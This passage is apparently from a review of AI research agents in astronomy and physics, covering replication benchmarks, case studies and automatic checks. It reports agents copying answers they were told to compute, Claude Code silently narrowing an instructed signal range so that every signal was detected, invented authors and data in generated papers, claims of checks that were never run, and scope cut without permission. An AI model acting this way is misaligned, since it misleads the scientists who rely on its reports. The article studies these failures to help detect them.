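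In another version of the benchmark, the papers still contained the answers, but agents were instructed to compute every result and never fall back on the paper's values. Some agents copied the answers anyway, often after several failed attempts at the calculation, and gained 15 to 20 percentage points or more. Sonnet 3.7 went from 19% to 46%, and o4-mini from 8% to 23%. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 did not gain, although each model was run only once in this version.

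When an astronomer asks an agent to repeat a published analysis as a check, the answers have not been removed as they would be in a benchmark, so the agent can usually read the expected number. A match therefore does not show that the agent did the calculation. With new data, the agent has no answer to copy, but it may make up a result if it gets stuck.

### Tests of newer models

All seven models are more than a year old. Ye planned to add Gemini 3, but no later scores seem to have come out. Current models would probably do better, judging by a test of 70 scientific workflows that the Terminal-Bench team released in August 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10.5% of them, and the newer Claude Opus 5 completed 30.0%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from such results that an old model's score is a poor guide to a new model's.

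Complete replications are still rare, however. In *PRBench* (March 2026), which covers 30 physics papers, the best agent scored 34%, and no agent reproduced a whole paper. In *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026), which draws on several sciences but not astronomy, GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the papers. It scored 73% for modelling and 53% for validation, which includes reproducing the key results.

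*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) goes further by not giving the agent a paper to follow. Forty-two physicists turned their own research into 56 projects, and for each one the agent has to find the literature, plan and carry out the work, and write a paper. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding in 27.4% of attempts. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 44.6% of the projects, but still failed about four in ten attempts on those projects. So the newest models still have a gap between their average and best attempts, as Sonnet 4.5 did.

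To pass, an attempt had to get the right numbers and meet the requirements that physicists considered essential for valid science. Opus 5.5's numbers passed the automatic checks in 45.8% of attempts, but an AI reviewer rejected two-fifths of those for failing one of these requirements. Physicists also found grading errors when they reviewed 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra. Nine more should have passed, which raised the model's score from 14.9% to 20.2%.

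### Rerunning code and rebuilding a result

Agents do far better when they receive the original code. In *CORE-Bench Hard*, the agent has to install the software that a paper's code needs, run the code and answer questions about the output. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the maintainers' own agent software and 78% with Claude Code. The 78% rose to 95.5% after people corrected the grading, and the maintainers declared the benchmark solved. A low score can therefore reflect the software around a model as much as the model itself. The same may be true of ReplicationBench, which used a simple set of tools.

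Rerunning the code shows that the code produces the published result, but also repeats any mistakes in it, such as the dust error in the original Dark Energy Survey analysis. An agent that rebuilt that analysis with the correct dust law would avoid the error but might fail a replication test, because its answer would differ from the published one.

Rebuilding an analysis seems to be easier when the methods are standard. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents write new analysis code for 48 social science papers that people had already reproduced. With the three best agents, more than 70% of the results were within the 95% confidence intervals. This criterion is fairly lenient, because a confidence interval allows for differences between samples, but the agents analysed the same data as the original researchers and should have got almost identical results.

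*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Faraday, an agent trained specifically to replicate results. Faraday receives a paper with one figure blacked out and has 60 minutes to recreate that figure, on a smaller scale if necessary. It is a small language model that directs a coding agent built on the much larger GPT-5.5. In one run, a neural network failed to learn, and the coding agent tried to construct the network by hand instead of training it. Faraday stopped this and found a way to train the network properly. Nguyen had to intervene similarly when Claude Code tuned a number to 0.27 to make CLAX-PT pass its tests.

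Faraday was trained on machine learning papers. On papers about using AI in other sciences, which were not part of its training, it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks. However, an AI judge gave the scores, and its rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts (a correlation of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1). The experts did not agree much more with each other, at 0.30. Both figures come from tasks that the researchers chose because two versions of the judge disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be better. The paper's examples come from fields such as chemistry and materials science, and it is unclear how well Faraday would do in astronomy.

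### Choices that a paper leaves open

Some replication failures occur partly because papers omit necessary details. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had agents try to reproduce 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*. For eleven of them, an agent had to make at least one choice the paper left open before it could calculate the published number. For a paper on fast-moving stars in the cluster ω Centauri, for example, the agents could not find the full MCMC settings. A human expert reviewed the list of gaps, but Wang and colleagues warn that some may come from faulty text extraction or missing supplements. They also don't name the models, so it's hard to compare their results with other tests.

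In one case examined more closely, agents tried to reproduce a 2022 paper about old, metal-poor stars near the centre of our Galaxy. Every run confirmed that these stars are concentrated towards the centre, but the agents couldn't reproduce the published spread of the group, about 2.7 kiloparsecs (thousands of parsecs). The paper doesn't specify which stars to include, whether to leave out the area near the plane of the Galaxy, or whether to correct the parallaxes in this step. With three options for the first choice and two for each of the others, there were twelve possible analyses. All twelve ran without errors and gave results from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, but only one matched the published value.

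A small parallax correction can noticeably change the calculated distance to a faraway star. Gaia's parallaxes are slightly too small on average, and the paper mentions a correction of 0.02 milliarcseconds (thousandths of an arcsecond). A star with a measured parallax of 0.125 milliarcseconds appears to be 8,000 parsecs away, roughly as far as the Galactic centre. Adding the correction raises the parallax to 0.145 milliarcseconds and reduces the calculated distance to about 6,900 parsecs. The agents had read the correction but did not identify it as relevant to this calculation until the twelve results showed its effect.

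Wang and colleagues fixed all twelve analyses in advance and ran every one before comparing the results with the published value of 2.7. An agent that tried options until one matched would pass a replication test without understanding why that option was right. ReplicationBench has less of this problem than most tests because the papers' authors wrote detailed instructions, so vague papers probably explain only a small part of its low scores.

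### When no answer exists yet

Ye and colleagues chose replication because they believe it predicts how reliable an agent will be in real research. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also picked papers with available data and reproducible results. In new research, someone has to decide which question to ask, which data to trust and which method to use, and the data may not be able to answer the question.

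Comparing results with published numbers also exposes mistakes that an agent's own checks miss. In *FrontierPhysics*, the physicists found a lack of rigorous reasoning in 48% of GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts. Often the agent had checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. The benchmark's reference values revealed the error, but with new data there would have been no reference value, and the agent would have reported a wrong result that had passed its own checks.

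*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that in much of empirical science, only nature can verify a result, through experiments designed to prove a hypothesis wrong. Astronomers can sometimes run such tests using other observations. Without the published 2.7 kiloparsecs, nobody could have told from the twelve results alone which one to believe. But astronomers can test the parallax correction on quasars, which are so far away that their true parallax is practically zero. Any average parallax Gaia measures for them is therefore an error, and its size shows how much to correct.

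## Do agents do what was asked and report what they did?

Comparing an agent's result with a published value can show that the result is wrong, but not whether the agent did the work it describes. Suppose an astronomer asks an agent to test a fit on 100 artificial datasets and report how often the fit recovers the true values. If the agent runs all 100 tests with a wrong unit in the code, it makes an honest error, because its report still describes what it did. If it drops the 20 noisiest datasets without mentioning it, it silently changes the task. If it writes that every fit converged but never ran a convergence test, it claims a check it didn't do. If it gives up on the fits and writes down a plausible recovery rate, it fabricates the result.

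Anyone can apply these terms by comparing the agent's report with the request and the record of the work, without knowing why the agent acted as it did. They also call for different checks, since a reader can find an honest error in the code but has to compare the code with the original request to notice the missing datasets.

### A gravitational-wave search by Claude Code and Codex

*Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (Inguglia, 2026) compares what two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, did when given the same written instructions. The task was to test a search for merging black holes in simulated data from the Einstein Telescope, a proposed gravitational-wave detector.

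Such searches use matched filtering. Theory predicts the waveform that two black holes of given masses produce, and the program slides this template along the noisy data to see where the two agree. Frequencies with a lot of noise count for less. The result is a signal-to-noise ratio for each time t:

ρ(t) = (4/σ) · |∫ d(f) h*(f) e^(2πift) / S(f) df|, with σ² = 4 ∫ |h(f)|² / S(f) df

Here d is the data and h is the template, both functions of frequency f. The star marks the complex conjugate, and S is the strength of the noise at each frequency. Noise typically shifts the measured ρ of a signal by about 1, and this search counted a detection when ρ exceeded 8.

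The instructions had seven steps:

1. Measure the noise at each frequency from ten files of simulated detector data.
2. Build a bank of templates that covers a range of black-hole masses.
3. Add 100 artificial signals to two-second stretches of noise.
4. Compare each stretch with every template and count the detections.
5. Save the results and plot them.
6. Have two further language models summarise the results and write a paper.
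7. Write a self-report on the results, the computing time and the agent's own behaviour.

In the first run, the artificial signals were unrealistically loud. For the second, Inguglia asked for signals with ρ between 7 and 50.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1: signals detected | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Run 1: average ρ | 298.8 | 298.7 |
| Run 1: time | 3.4 minutes | 15.9 minutes |
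| Run 2: intended range of ρ | 8 to 48 | 7 to 50 |
| Run 2: signals detected | 100 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Run 2: lowest measured ρ | 9.23 | 7.97 |
| Run 2: time | 3.5 minutes | 6.0 minutes |

The two agents produced almost identical numbers in the first run, but they handled mistakes in the instructions differently. There were three mistakes, including an option that the software doesn't have and file numbers that were off by one. Claude Code fixed all three without telling the user. Codex reported each problem, corrected the program and restarted that stage, which accounts for most of the extra time. Codex also rewrote its program to calculate the 3,396 templates once, instead of recalculating them for each of the 100 signals.

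Both agents built banks of about 3,400 templates, although the instructions set a target of fewer than 1,000. Inguglia blames the instructions, because their low frequency limit requires more templates. Neither agent seems to have loosened the settings to meet the target.

In the second run, Claude Code raised the lower limit from 7 to 8, the detection threshold, without reporting the change. This removed the signals most likely to be missed. Inguglia writes that it guaranteed a perfect score, but noise can still push a signal at 8 below the threshold. The difference between 99 and 100 detections means little by itself. If Codex spread its signals evenly between 7 and 50, only about two in 100 would have been below 8.

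The change matters more for a real search. Astronomers divide the number of detected mergers by the detection efficiency to estimate how many occurred, so overestimating the efficiency makes mergers look rarer than they are. Weak signals are also the most common. If sources are spread evenly through nearby space, the number of signals louder than ρ falls as 1/ρ³, so a third of signals above 7 lie between 7 and 8, the range Claude Code left out.

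Inguglia calls the instruction ambiguous because it did not say whether to include signals below the threshold. But the range was explicit, and Codex followed it. Neither agent asked what the user wanted. The comparison, with one simple pipeline and two runs, is too small to show that Codex generally follows instructions more faithfully, and Inguglia offers the findings as hypotheses to test. Still, a user who looked only at the detection counts would not have known that the agents had run different experiments.

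### Invented details in the finished papers

The agents also produced a paper in each run. Codex's papers were technical notes of about three pages, and Inguglia found no fabrication in them. Claude Code's two papers were about twice as long and explained more of the physics, but both listed invented authors and included a table of black-hole masses that the pipeline had never recorded.

In the first run, the invented authors were "A. N. Author", "B. C. Collaborator" and "D. E. Researcher". Few readers would take these for real people, although each name came with a real institution. The table is more serious because it looks like data.

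The same paper contains two mistakes that are harder to notice, and a reader could discover them only by opening the files behind the paper. It gives the mass of the heavier black hole in each artificial signal as 40 to 100 solar masses, but that is the range covered by the templates. The range for the signals was 50 to 80. The paper also gives the average ρ as 292.81, while Claude Code's self-report gives 298.8.

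These faults may not come from the agent that ran the search. Claude Code passed its results to a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for a summary, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the paper. Codex used GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 for these steps and required the summary to follow a fixed format. If a summary leaves out the masses, the writing model has to omit them or make up plausible values. So the difference between the papers may be due to the models, the summaries or both.

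### How good are Denario's papers?

Denario also separates the analysis from the writing. To evaluate Denario, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues asked experts on their own team to score the 13 example papers published with their article. The scale ran from 0 to 10, with 5 for a normal paper. Three papers scored below average and most scored above it, some of them 8 or 9.

The experts knew that Denario had written the papers, and the team calls the scores highly subjective. The team also evaluated only its published examples, so the scores don't show what share of Denario's output is useful. One outsider, New York University graduate student Matthew Daunt, watched Denario generate papers during a talk in September 2025 and told Sokol that even the best ones didn't look very useful scientifically.

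The experts' comments are more informative than their scores. The experts judged a paper on the asteroid belt to be sound, but its main finding, that the dominant type of asteroid changes with distance from the Sun, was already well known. They considered another paper, which compared five models of a black-hole merger, about as good as an undergraduate project. A paper on mass transfer between two stars had a blank figure, which the team fixed by changing the code slightly. Another asteroid paper included a plot that seemed to show features nobody had discussed before, but Denario didn't point them out.

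In a materials science test, Denario failed completely on two of ten prompts. On the other eight, it always recognised the topic but never scored more than 1 out of 3 for new insight. Some of its values were wrong by a factor of ten. The evaluators also saw signs that it sometimes relied on remembered information instead of the data it had received.

Following a prompt exactly can also cause errors. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues gave Denario solutions to an equation for fluid flow and told it that the solutions differed in their starting conditions. They actually differed in viscosity, as another line of the prompt indicated. Denario repeated the wrong description throughout its paper. The team takes this as a sign of robustness, because the system followed its instructions instead of repeating the literature, but a careful colleague would have pointed out the contradiction.

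### Denario's fabricated success

In the worst case, which came from biology, the team asked Denario for the three-dimensional structures of cyclic peptides, small ring-shaped molecules made of amino acids. The problem has well-established solutions, but Denario's programs kept producing structures with serious geometric flaws, even after the team added detailed requirements. After several attempts, Denario wrote a paper that reported success and included plots of the results. The team couldn't find the solutions anywhere. The code lacked the numerical solver needed to calculate them, and the paper's description of that solver was conspicuously vague.

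Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues think the writing agent relied on its training about the problem rather than on the results. Descriptions of the solution are easy to find in the literature, but the working code is mostly inside large licensed software packages. A model could have learned what a successful paper looks like without learning how to do the calculation. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it.

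They saw such "cheating" only once, but they checked only some of the papers exhaustively, so other cases may have gone unnoticed. For one astrophysics paper, the team wrote new code without looking at Denario's and got very similar results, which is good evidence that this analysis was real. Many of the prompts also include the sentence "Do not create dummy data", which suggests that the developers had seen invented data or at least expected it. Other systems fabricate too. According to Sokol, the physicist Matthew Schwartz caught many fabrications while closely supervising Claude.

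### 114 of 135 papers fail an integrity check

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, is the largest test of whether agents report their work accurately. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, each proposed follow-up research to their own papers. Nine agents each attempted all 15 projects, producing 135 papers. The projects cover fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. None is in astronomy, but like much of astronomy they consist entirely of computation.

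Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a description of what the new paper had to achieve. The instructions also included the rules of conduct, for example that every number in the paper must trace back to a log. An AI judge built on GPT-6 Astra then graded the paper, code and logs four times. No paper met all the scientists' requirements, and 114 failed the integrity check. One paper can have several defects:

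| Defect | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| The agent used test data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Results of the older method are misreported | 15 |
| The code contains typed-in results presented as calculated | 2 |

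A single defect was enough to fail a paper, but 104 of the 135 papers would still have failed if the pass mark had been 90% of the criteria. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed the integrity check, compared with 6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the papers by the other six agents, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, passed.

Many of the defects are fairly small. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) read the judge's explanations and found papers that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, or ten repeat runs when the agent had done nine. They also had a second judge, built on Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 of them, while the original judge had passed 6, so the number of failures depends on the judge. Both judges rated OpenAI's agents highest, which suggests that the original judge's ranking was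 not simply a preference for its own company's models.

One of the failures shows how an agent can come to make an unsupported claim that it checked its work. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of function at two settings, but its launch script left out all four runs at one setting. The model then wrote a program to check that every run was complete, but gave it the launch script's list instead of the original plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete and could not have detected the four missing ones.

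Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that the agent checked its own work too leniently in 58. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but continued without fixing it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission. Some of these agents disclosed the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, acknowledged that its method had missed its targets and then wrote a paper about the shortfall, so a reader would know that the paper fell short of what the scientist had asked for.

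### Misplaced numbers or invented ones?

A number that contradicts the records may be invented, or it may be a real result from the wrong run. To see which is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 211 reported results from the *Into the Unknown* papers by hand. They traced 158 to the right source. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as a different quantity, and 6 did not appear at all. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are in the agent's files as a different quantity.

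Some of the mix-ups are easy to recognise. One paper credited its new method with the older method's accuracy of 0.9992. Another gave a standard deviation instead of an average. An astronomer's agent could make a similar mistake by reporting the best value from one chain with the error from another.

But the estimate is weaker evidence against fabrication than it seems. The agents' files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match one of them by chance. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered reported values to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched a number somewhere in the files. The 47 misplaced results make up 89% of the 53 unsupported ones, about the share that chance matches alone could produce. For example, one paper reported that a method needed 1.57 times as many operations, and the only match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.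 The recognisable mix-ups are therefore better evidence than the overall percentage, and the true share of invented numbers remains uncertain. A useful automatic check has to establish which run produced a number, not just whether the number exists in the files.

### Possible causes

Lack of time probably doesn't explain the failures in *Into the Unknown*. The agents had no time limit, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues relaunched them up to five times to let them improve their work. Papers that passed the integrity check took a median of 2.3 hours, while those that failed took 9.2 hours, but the length of the run made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for differences between agents and tasks.

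Pressure to deliver something is a more plausible explanation. Denario's peptide paper came after repeated failures, and in ReplicationBench some agents copied the published answer after failing to calculate it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which language models misreported their own actions under pressure or exploited the tests when a task was impossible. But in the astronomy cases, nobody has compared the same agent on the same task with and without permission to report failure. Such an experiment would need few resources and would show how much of the problem comes from the demand for a finished result.

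Other failures happen without pressure. A writing model without access to the data can easily attach a number to the wrong quantity, and a check built from the same list as the work will miss anything the list left out. Better records and summaries could prevent both.

It's also hard to infer an agent's goal from its actions. Inguglia suggests that Claude Code changed the 7 in its instructions because it was pursuing a clean test with 100% detection instead of the test the user wanted, which AI safety researchers call goal misgeneralization. Elsewhere in the paper, Inguglia writes that Claude Code treated the 7 as a mistake. If so, it was trying to help, but it should have told the user that it thought the number was wrong. A single changed number isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

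Agents don't always make their results look better than they are. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which researchers reviewed all the code the agents submitted and the records of their model calls. The researchers found no significant reward hacking, which in this experiment would have meant deceiving the grader with an attractive but unsupported result. The agents started with more marketable claims, then dropped them in favour of negative results. Some of the researchers' collaborators thought the agents had dropped those claims too early.

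## Which automatic checks catch a wrong result?

A program can do much of the work of tracing every number in a paper back to the run that produced it, which is tedious by hand. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) describes auto_research, a team of agents that downloads raw X-ray data from a NASA archive, analyses them and writes a report. The agents use a toolkit of analysis programs and can add a program when one is missing.

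Before an agent can hand in a report, a validator checks every number in it. The validator accepts a number only if it appears in the recorded output of a toolkit program or in the user's request, or if the report gives its location in a cited paper. Output from throwaway scripts, failed runs or runs on synthetic data doesn't count.

Under this rule, many values that an agent might have made up are reported as missing instead. Zhou ran one analysis six times, three of them with weaker models in the main roles. Two runs measured all 14 requested quantities. The other four measured 8 or 12 and listed the rest as not measured. In one of these four, an agent had calculated two of the missing values in a throwaway script without subtracting the background, and the lead agent left them out of the results.

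The instructions also tell the agents that reporting a failure carries no penalty, and some evidence suggests that this helps. Zhou cites an experiment in which Yang and colleagues gave seven models tasks with missing or insufficient data. The models used synthetic data without disclosing it in 20.6% of runs when the instructions forbade them to report a failure, and in 3.2% when they were free to report one. When free to report a failure, they still produced synthetic data in more than half of the runs, but they nearly always disclosed it.

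The validator doesn't compare numbers from cited papers with the text of those papers, because text extracted from PDF files is unreliable. It also confirms only that a number appears somewhere in the cited output, so an agent could still report an average as an error bar. A wrong number could also match one in the output by chance, though this should happen less often than in the search by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, which covered all of an agent's files.

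### Traceable numbers that are still wrong

CMBAgent's Hubble constant of 69.99 would pass a provenance check because the program did print that value. Zhou's own tests, which use data from the Imaging X-ray Polarimetry Explorer (IXPE), include several results of this kind. The IXPE satellite measures how strongly X-rays vibrate in one preferred direction (the polarization degree, in percent) and which direction that is (the polarization angle).

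In the first test, the agents had to reproduce published results for Cygnus X-1, a black hole with a companion star. All 14 quantities agreed with the published values within 3σ, and the four angles agreed within 0.5σ. But all ten quantities that describe the polarization degree were lower than the published values. For May 2022, the agents found 3.37 ± 0.20%, while the published value is 4.01 ± 0.20%.

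A 3σ limit is too lenient here because it treats the two results as independent measurements, when both come from the same X-rays. Random noise should affect them almost equally, so most of the offset must come from the method. The agents reported the offset as systematic but did not find its cause. A companion paper on another pipeline traced it to the way the analysis weights individual X-rays.

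In another test, the agents compared polarization with hardness, a measure of how much of a source's X-ray light is at high energies. Across 24 observations, the two were very strongly correlated (0.947 on a scale from −1 to 1). But the agents did not correct for gas between the sources and Earth, which absorbs mostly low-energy X-rays. Two observations of a heavily obscured source therefore appeared harder than they were and fell at the top end of the trend. Every number was traceable, but the sources weren't comparable without that correction. The correlation does hold within two of the three sources with enough data to test separately.

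The agents did avoid overstating one result. They searched 12 stretches of data for a time lag between two components of the polarization, and one stretch showed a lag with a chance probability of 0.6%. With 12 attempts, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.994¹², or about 7%, so they reported a candidate instead of a detection. Even the 7% may be too low, because the calculation behind the 0.6% shuffles the measurements in time, which ignores any tendency of neighbouring measurements to resemble each other.

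Provenance checks also miss errors in trusted code. One human-written program in the toolkit dropped data from one of the satellite's three detectors and added uncertainties where it should have added their squares. Any result from it would have had perfect provenance, and a person had to report the problem. Zhou also cites Kosmos, a research system that links each statement in its reports to the code or paper behind it. Independent scientists checked 102 of those statements and judged only 79.4% accurate.

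### Blinding in cosmology

Cosmologists worry that people tend to stop looking for mistakes once a result looks the way they expect. Many surveys therefore hide the true result until the method is final, a practice called blinding.

*The DECADE cosmic shear project IV* (2025), a weak-lensing analysis of 107 million galaxies, hides its result by changing the measurements. In its simplest form, this kind of blinding replaces the data d with

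d_blind = d + m(p_random) − m(p_reference)

where m is the model's prediction, p_reference a standard set of cosmological parameters and p_random a set chosen at random. A fit to the altered data gives parameters that are off by an unknown amount, but the analysts can still look for faults in the data and test their choices. Other surveys hide the result elsewhere. *Euclid preparation. XCV. Cosmology Likelihood for Observables in Euclid (CLOE)* (2026) lists schemes that alter the measured shapes of galaxies or the calibration of those shapes.

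The DESI galaxy survey blinds its analyses by shifting the redshifts in its catalogue. *Validating the Galaxy and Quasar Catalog-Level Blinding Scheme* (2024) tested this on simulated catalogues and found that the main analysis choices did not need to change after unblinding. *DESI 2024 VI* (2024) reports two small changes that the team made to one of its analyses after unblinding. One fixed a bug and moved the measurement by less than 0.1σ.

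Blinding keeps people from steering towards an expected answer, but it doesn't detect mistakes. A wrong dust law would shift a blinded supernova result just as much as an unblinded one. Blinding an agent by altering the data would also expose it if it copied the published answer, as some did in ReplicationBench, because the altered data would no longer support that answer. But the agent would have to be kept from the original data, which is hard when anyone can download them.

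### Sealed worlds with hidden truths

*HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines blinding with injection tests. The benchmark is from particle physics, but astronomers could build the same kind of test. An agent gets up to 7.5 hours to develop an analysis on one public dataset, simulated for the CMS detector at the Large Hadron Collider. The evaluators then freeze the agent's program and run it on 10 to 40 other simulated datasets, called sealed worlds. Each has its own hidden true values and slightly different detector behavior.

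In one of the four tasks, the agent must measure the mass of the Higgs boson. The real mass is about 125 GeV, but in a sealed world it might be 115 GeV. A program that returns the value from the literature will therefore be wrong in most worlds, as will one that the agent tuned to the public dataset.

The score covers the error bars as well as the values. If the program reports x ± σ in a world where the truth is t, the penalty is

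Δ = ln(σ / σ_ref) + ½(z² − 1), with z = (x − t)/σ

where σ_ref is the error of an analysis by human experts. The first term rewards precision, and the second punishes results that are further from the truth than their error bars allow. The final score is e^(−2Δ), with Δ averaged over the worlds, before some further terms for biases that all worlds share and for the quality of the method.

Suppose an agent's measurements are as good as the experts', but its error bars are half as large as they should be. The first term falls to −0.69, but the average z² rises from 1 to 4, so the second term adds 1.5. The total penalty is 0.81, which lowers the score to about 20% of the experts' score. If the error bars were instead twice as large as they should be, the score would be about 53% of the experts'.

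Novák and colleagues tested eleven models. Gemini 4 Argon reached 60% of the experts' score on average, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. The agents' error bars were too small far more often than too large. Results varied a lot between sessions. On the Higgs mass task, Opus 5.5 scored 89% in its best session but 49% on average. Agents given a detailed plan written by experts did no better than agents given a prompt with some background physics.

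To test the scoring, the researchers submitted analyses with deliberate flaws. On the Higgs mass task, a remembered value scored less than 1%, an analysis without part of the detector calibration scored 4%, and one with understated errors scored 34%. But an analysis that ignored part of the data still scored 76%, and one that tripled its errors scored 88%. The last score is probably so high because the evaluators recalculate the errors from the statistical model that comes with the analysis, so exaggerating them in the report barely lowers the score. The 76% and 88% scores are both above the best model's overall average, so a good score doesn't rule out a serious flaw.

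Many of the poor analyses of the Higgs mass also failed a goodness-of-fit test, which can be run without knowing the true answer and so would also work on real data. The planet searches in Stargazer showed that passing such a test is weaker evidence of a correct result than failing is of a wrong one.

In a task about calibrating jets (sprays of particles), six sessions with Gemini 4 Argon scored higher than the experts, with error bars about half as large. The experts had allowed for differences between simulations and nature, which lowered their scores because the sealed worlds contain no such differences. On real data, their caution might have been the better choice.

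### Coverage and the rank test

Astronomers can also test error bars without a benchmark if they can simulate their data. The simplest way is to measure coverage by simulating many datasets, analysing each one and counting how often the 68% interval contains the true value.

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a test that examines the whole posterior instead of one interval. It repeats four steps many times:

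1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset with that true value.
3. Run the analysis and draw L independent samples from its posterior.
4. Count how many samples are smaller than the true value. This count is the rank, a whole number from 0 to L.

If the analysis is correct, the true value behaves like one more sample from the posterior, so all its possible ranks among the samples should be about equally common.

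Suppose a quantity has a bell-shaped prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a measurement y of it has an error of 1. The correct posterior has mean y/2, variance 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. If a program uses the variance as the standard deviation, its posterior is about 30% too narrow, and the true value falls in the tails too often.

With 99 samples per simulation, the ranks run from 0 to 99. If the ranks are sorted into ten equal bins, each bin should contain 10% of them. With the mistake, the first and last bins contain about 18% each and the two middle bins about 7% each. The histogram is U-shaped, and the 68% interval contains the true value only 52% of the time. A posterior that is too wide gives a histogram with a hump in the middle, and a biased one gives a histogram that slopes.

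The test needs many simulations. With 1,000, the first bin would hold about 180 ranks instead of 100, far outside the normal scatter of about 10. With 20 simulations, it would hold about four instead of two, which could easily happen by chance.

Talts and colleagues make this mistake in their paper. For y = 2.1 in the same example, they give the posterior a standard deviation of 0.5 and conclude that a true value of 0 is more than two standard deviations from the mean. With the correct standard deviation, 0 is about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. Their argument that a single simulation provides little evidence of whether a program works doesn't depend on this mistake.

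An analysis that ignores the data and returns the prior also passes the rank test, because the true value and the samples both come from the prior. So someone has to check separately that the data have narrowed the posterior.

Coverage tests can also miss errors that average out. *Coverage is not enough* (2026) examines methods for measuring primordial non-Gaussianity, a slight departure from purely random ripples in the early universe. Some models that pass coverage tests are still biased, or misstate their uncertainty, when many datasets share one fixed true value. A method whose estimates are too high for some true values and too low for others can look fine on average. Since the universe has only one set of true values, astronomers should also test methods with the true values fixed near those they expect.

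### When the simulations misrepresent the data

Talts and colleagues stress that their test checks only the computation, not whether the model describes reality. Suppose a telescope's real noise is twice as large as an astronomer believes. If the simulations and the analysis both use the wrong value, the 68% intervals will contain the truth in 68% of the simulations but only about 38% of the time on real data. The error in the SNANA dust law was hard to find for the same reason.

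Data from a different simulator make a harder test. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) used several simulators to check estimates of σ₈, a measure of how clumpy the matter in the universe is. After the researchers removed the statistics that were incompatible between simulators, the estimates agreed across all the simulators, including one not used for training or selection. The method could still fail if the real universe differs from every simulator in the same way.

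The rank test can also measure how much a wrong model affects the results. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) generates data with one model and fits them with another. The further the ranks depart from equal frequencies, the worse the fitting method handles the mismatch.

White reports that a detector for unusual galaxies, part of the ASTRA system, succeeded on simulations but not on real data. On ten sealed datasets of 3,000 simulated galaxies each, it estimated the hidden share of unusual galaxies with an average error of 0.03 percentage points. It then flagged 197 of 4,999 real galaxies. According to spectra that the detector had not used, 16.8% of the flagged galaxies were physically distinctive, for example because of a growing black hole at the centre, compared with 18.2% of the whole sample.

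The detector found galaxies with extreme colours or sizes, as designed. The unusual galaxies in the sealed datasets had been shifted away from the normal ones in these properties, but real galaxies with unusual physics often have ordinary colours and sizes.

### Checking a result against physics

ASTRA also compares results with physical laws. Most of the system is ordinary code that runs the same checks every time. A language model only translates the user's questions. White distinguishes three levels of checking. The weakest checks units, the next compares a result with published relations, and the strongest derives the expected value from basic equations.

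The filament test that misled the agents shows why the levels differ. The relevant quantity is

Π = σᵥ / √(G · M/L)

where σᵥ is the spread of gas speeds in the filament, M/L its mass per unit length and G the gravitational constant. A filament in equilibrium has Π = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The 24 observed filaments have an average Π of 1.01, so their gas moves too fast for gravity alone to hold it, and their mass per length is about half the critical value. With the wrong equilibrium value of √2, about 1.41, the same gas would seem too slow to resist gravity.

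Checking the units can't distinguish the two values, because both are pure numbers. Looking up the value is safer but depends on the source. The note that misled White's agents in six runs attributed the wrong number to a real 1964 paper. ASTRA calculated the balance of pressure and gravity in a long cylinder of gas, obtained 1/√2 and flagged the supplied value as wrong by a factor of two.

ASTRA's database had contained the same wrong value, and the derivation caught it there too. White describes that error as deliberate, but according to an appendix, an earlier version of the paper contained it, so it may have started as a mistake.

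The strongest kind of check did well here, but only one of ASTRA's six test cases reaches that level. The derivation assumes gas at a single temperature, and magnetic fields could change the answer. White therefore claims only that the check always runs, not that its result is always right. The comparison also favours ASTRA, because its developer had programmed this derivation in advance, while nobody had asked the agents to derive the value. An instruction to derive every benchmark and tuned number might have helped them, and it would also have exposed the 0.27 that passed every test in CLAX-PT.

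A much simpler automatic check, inserting each report's numbers into its own formulas, would also have caught the error. All six reports that gave the wrong value included the correct formula for the critical mass, which contradicts that value.

### Do reviewing agents find errors independently?

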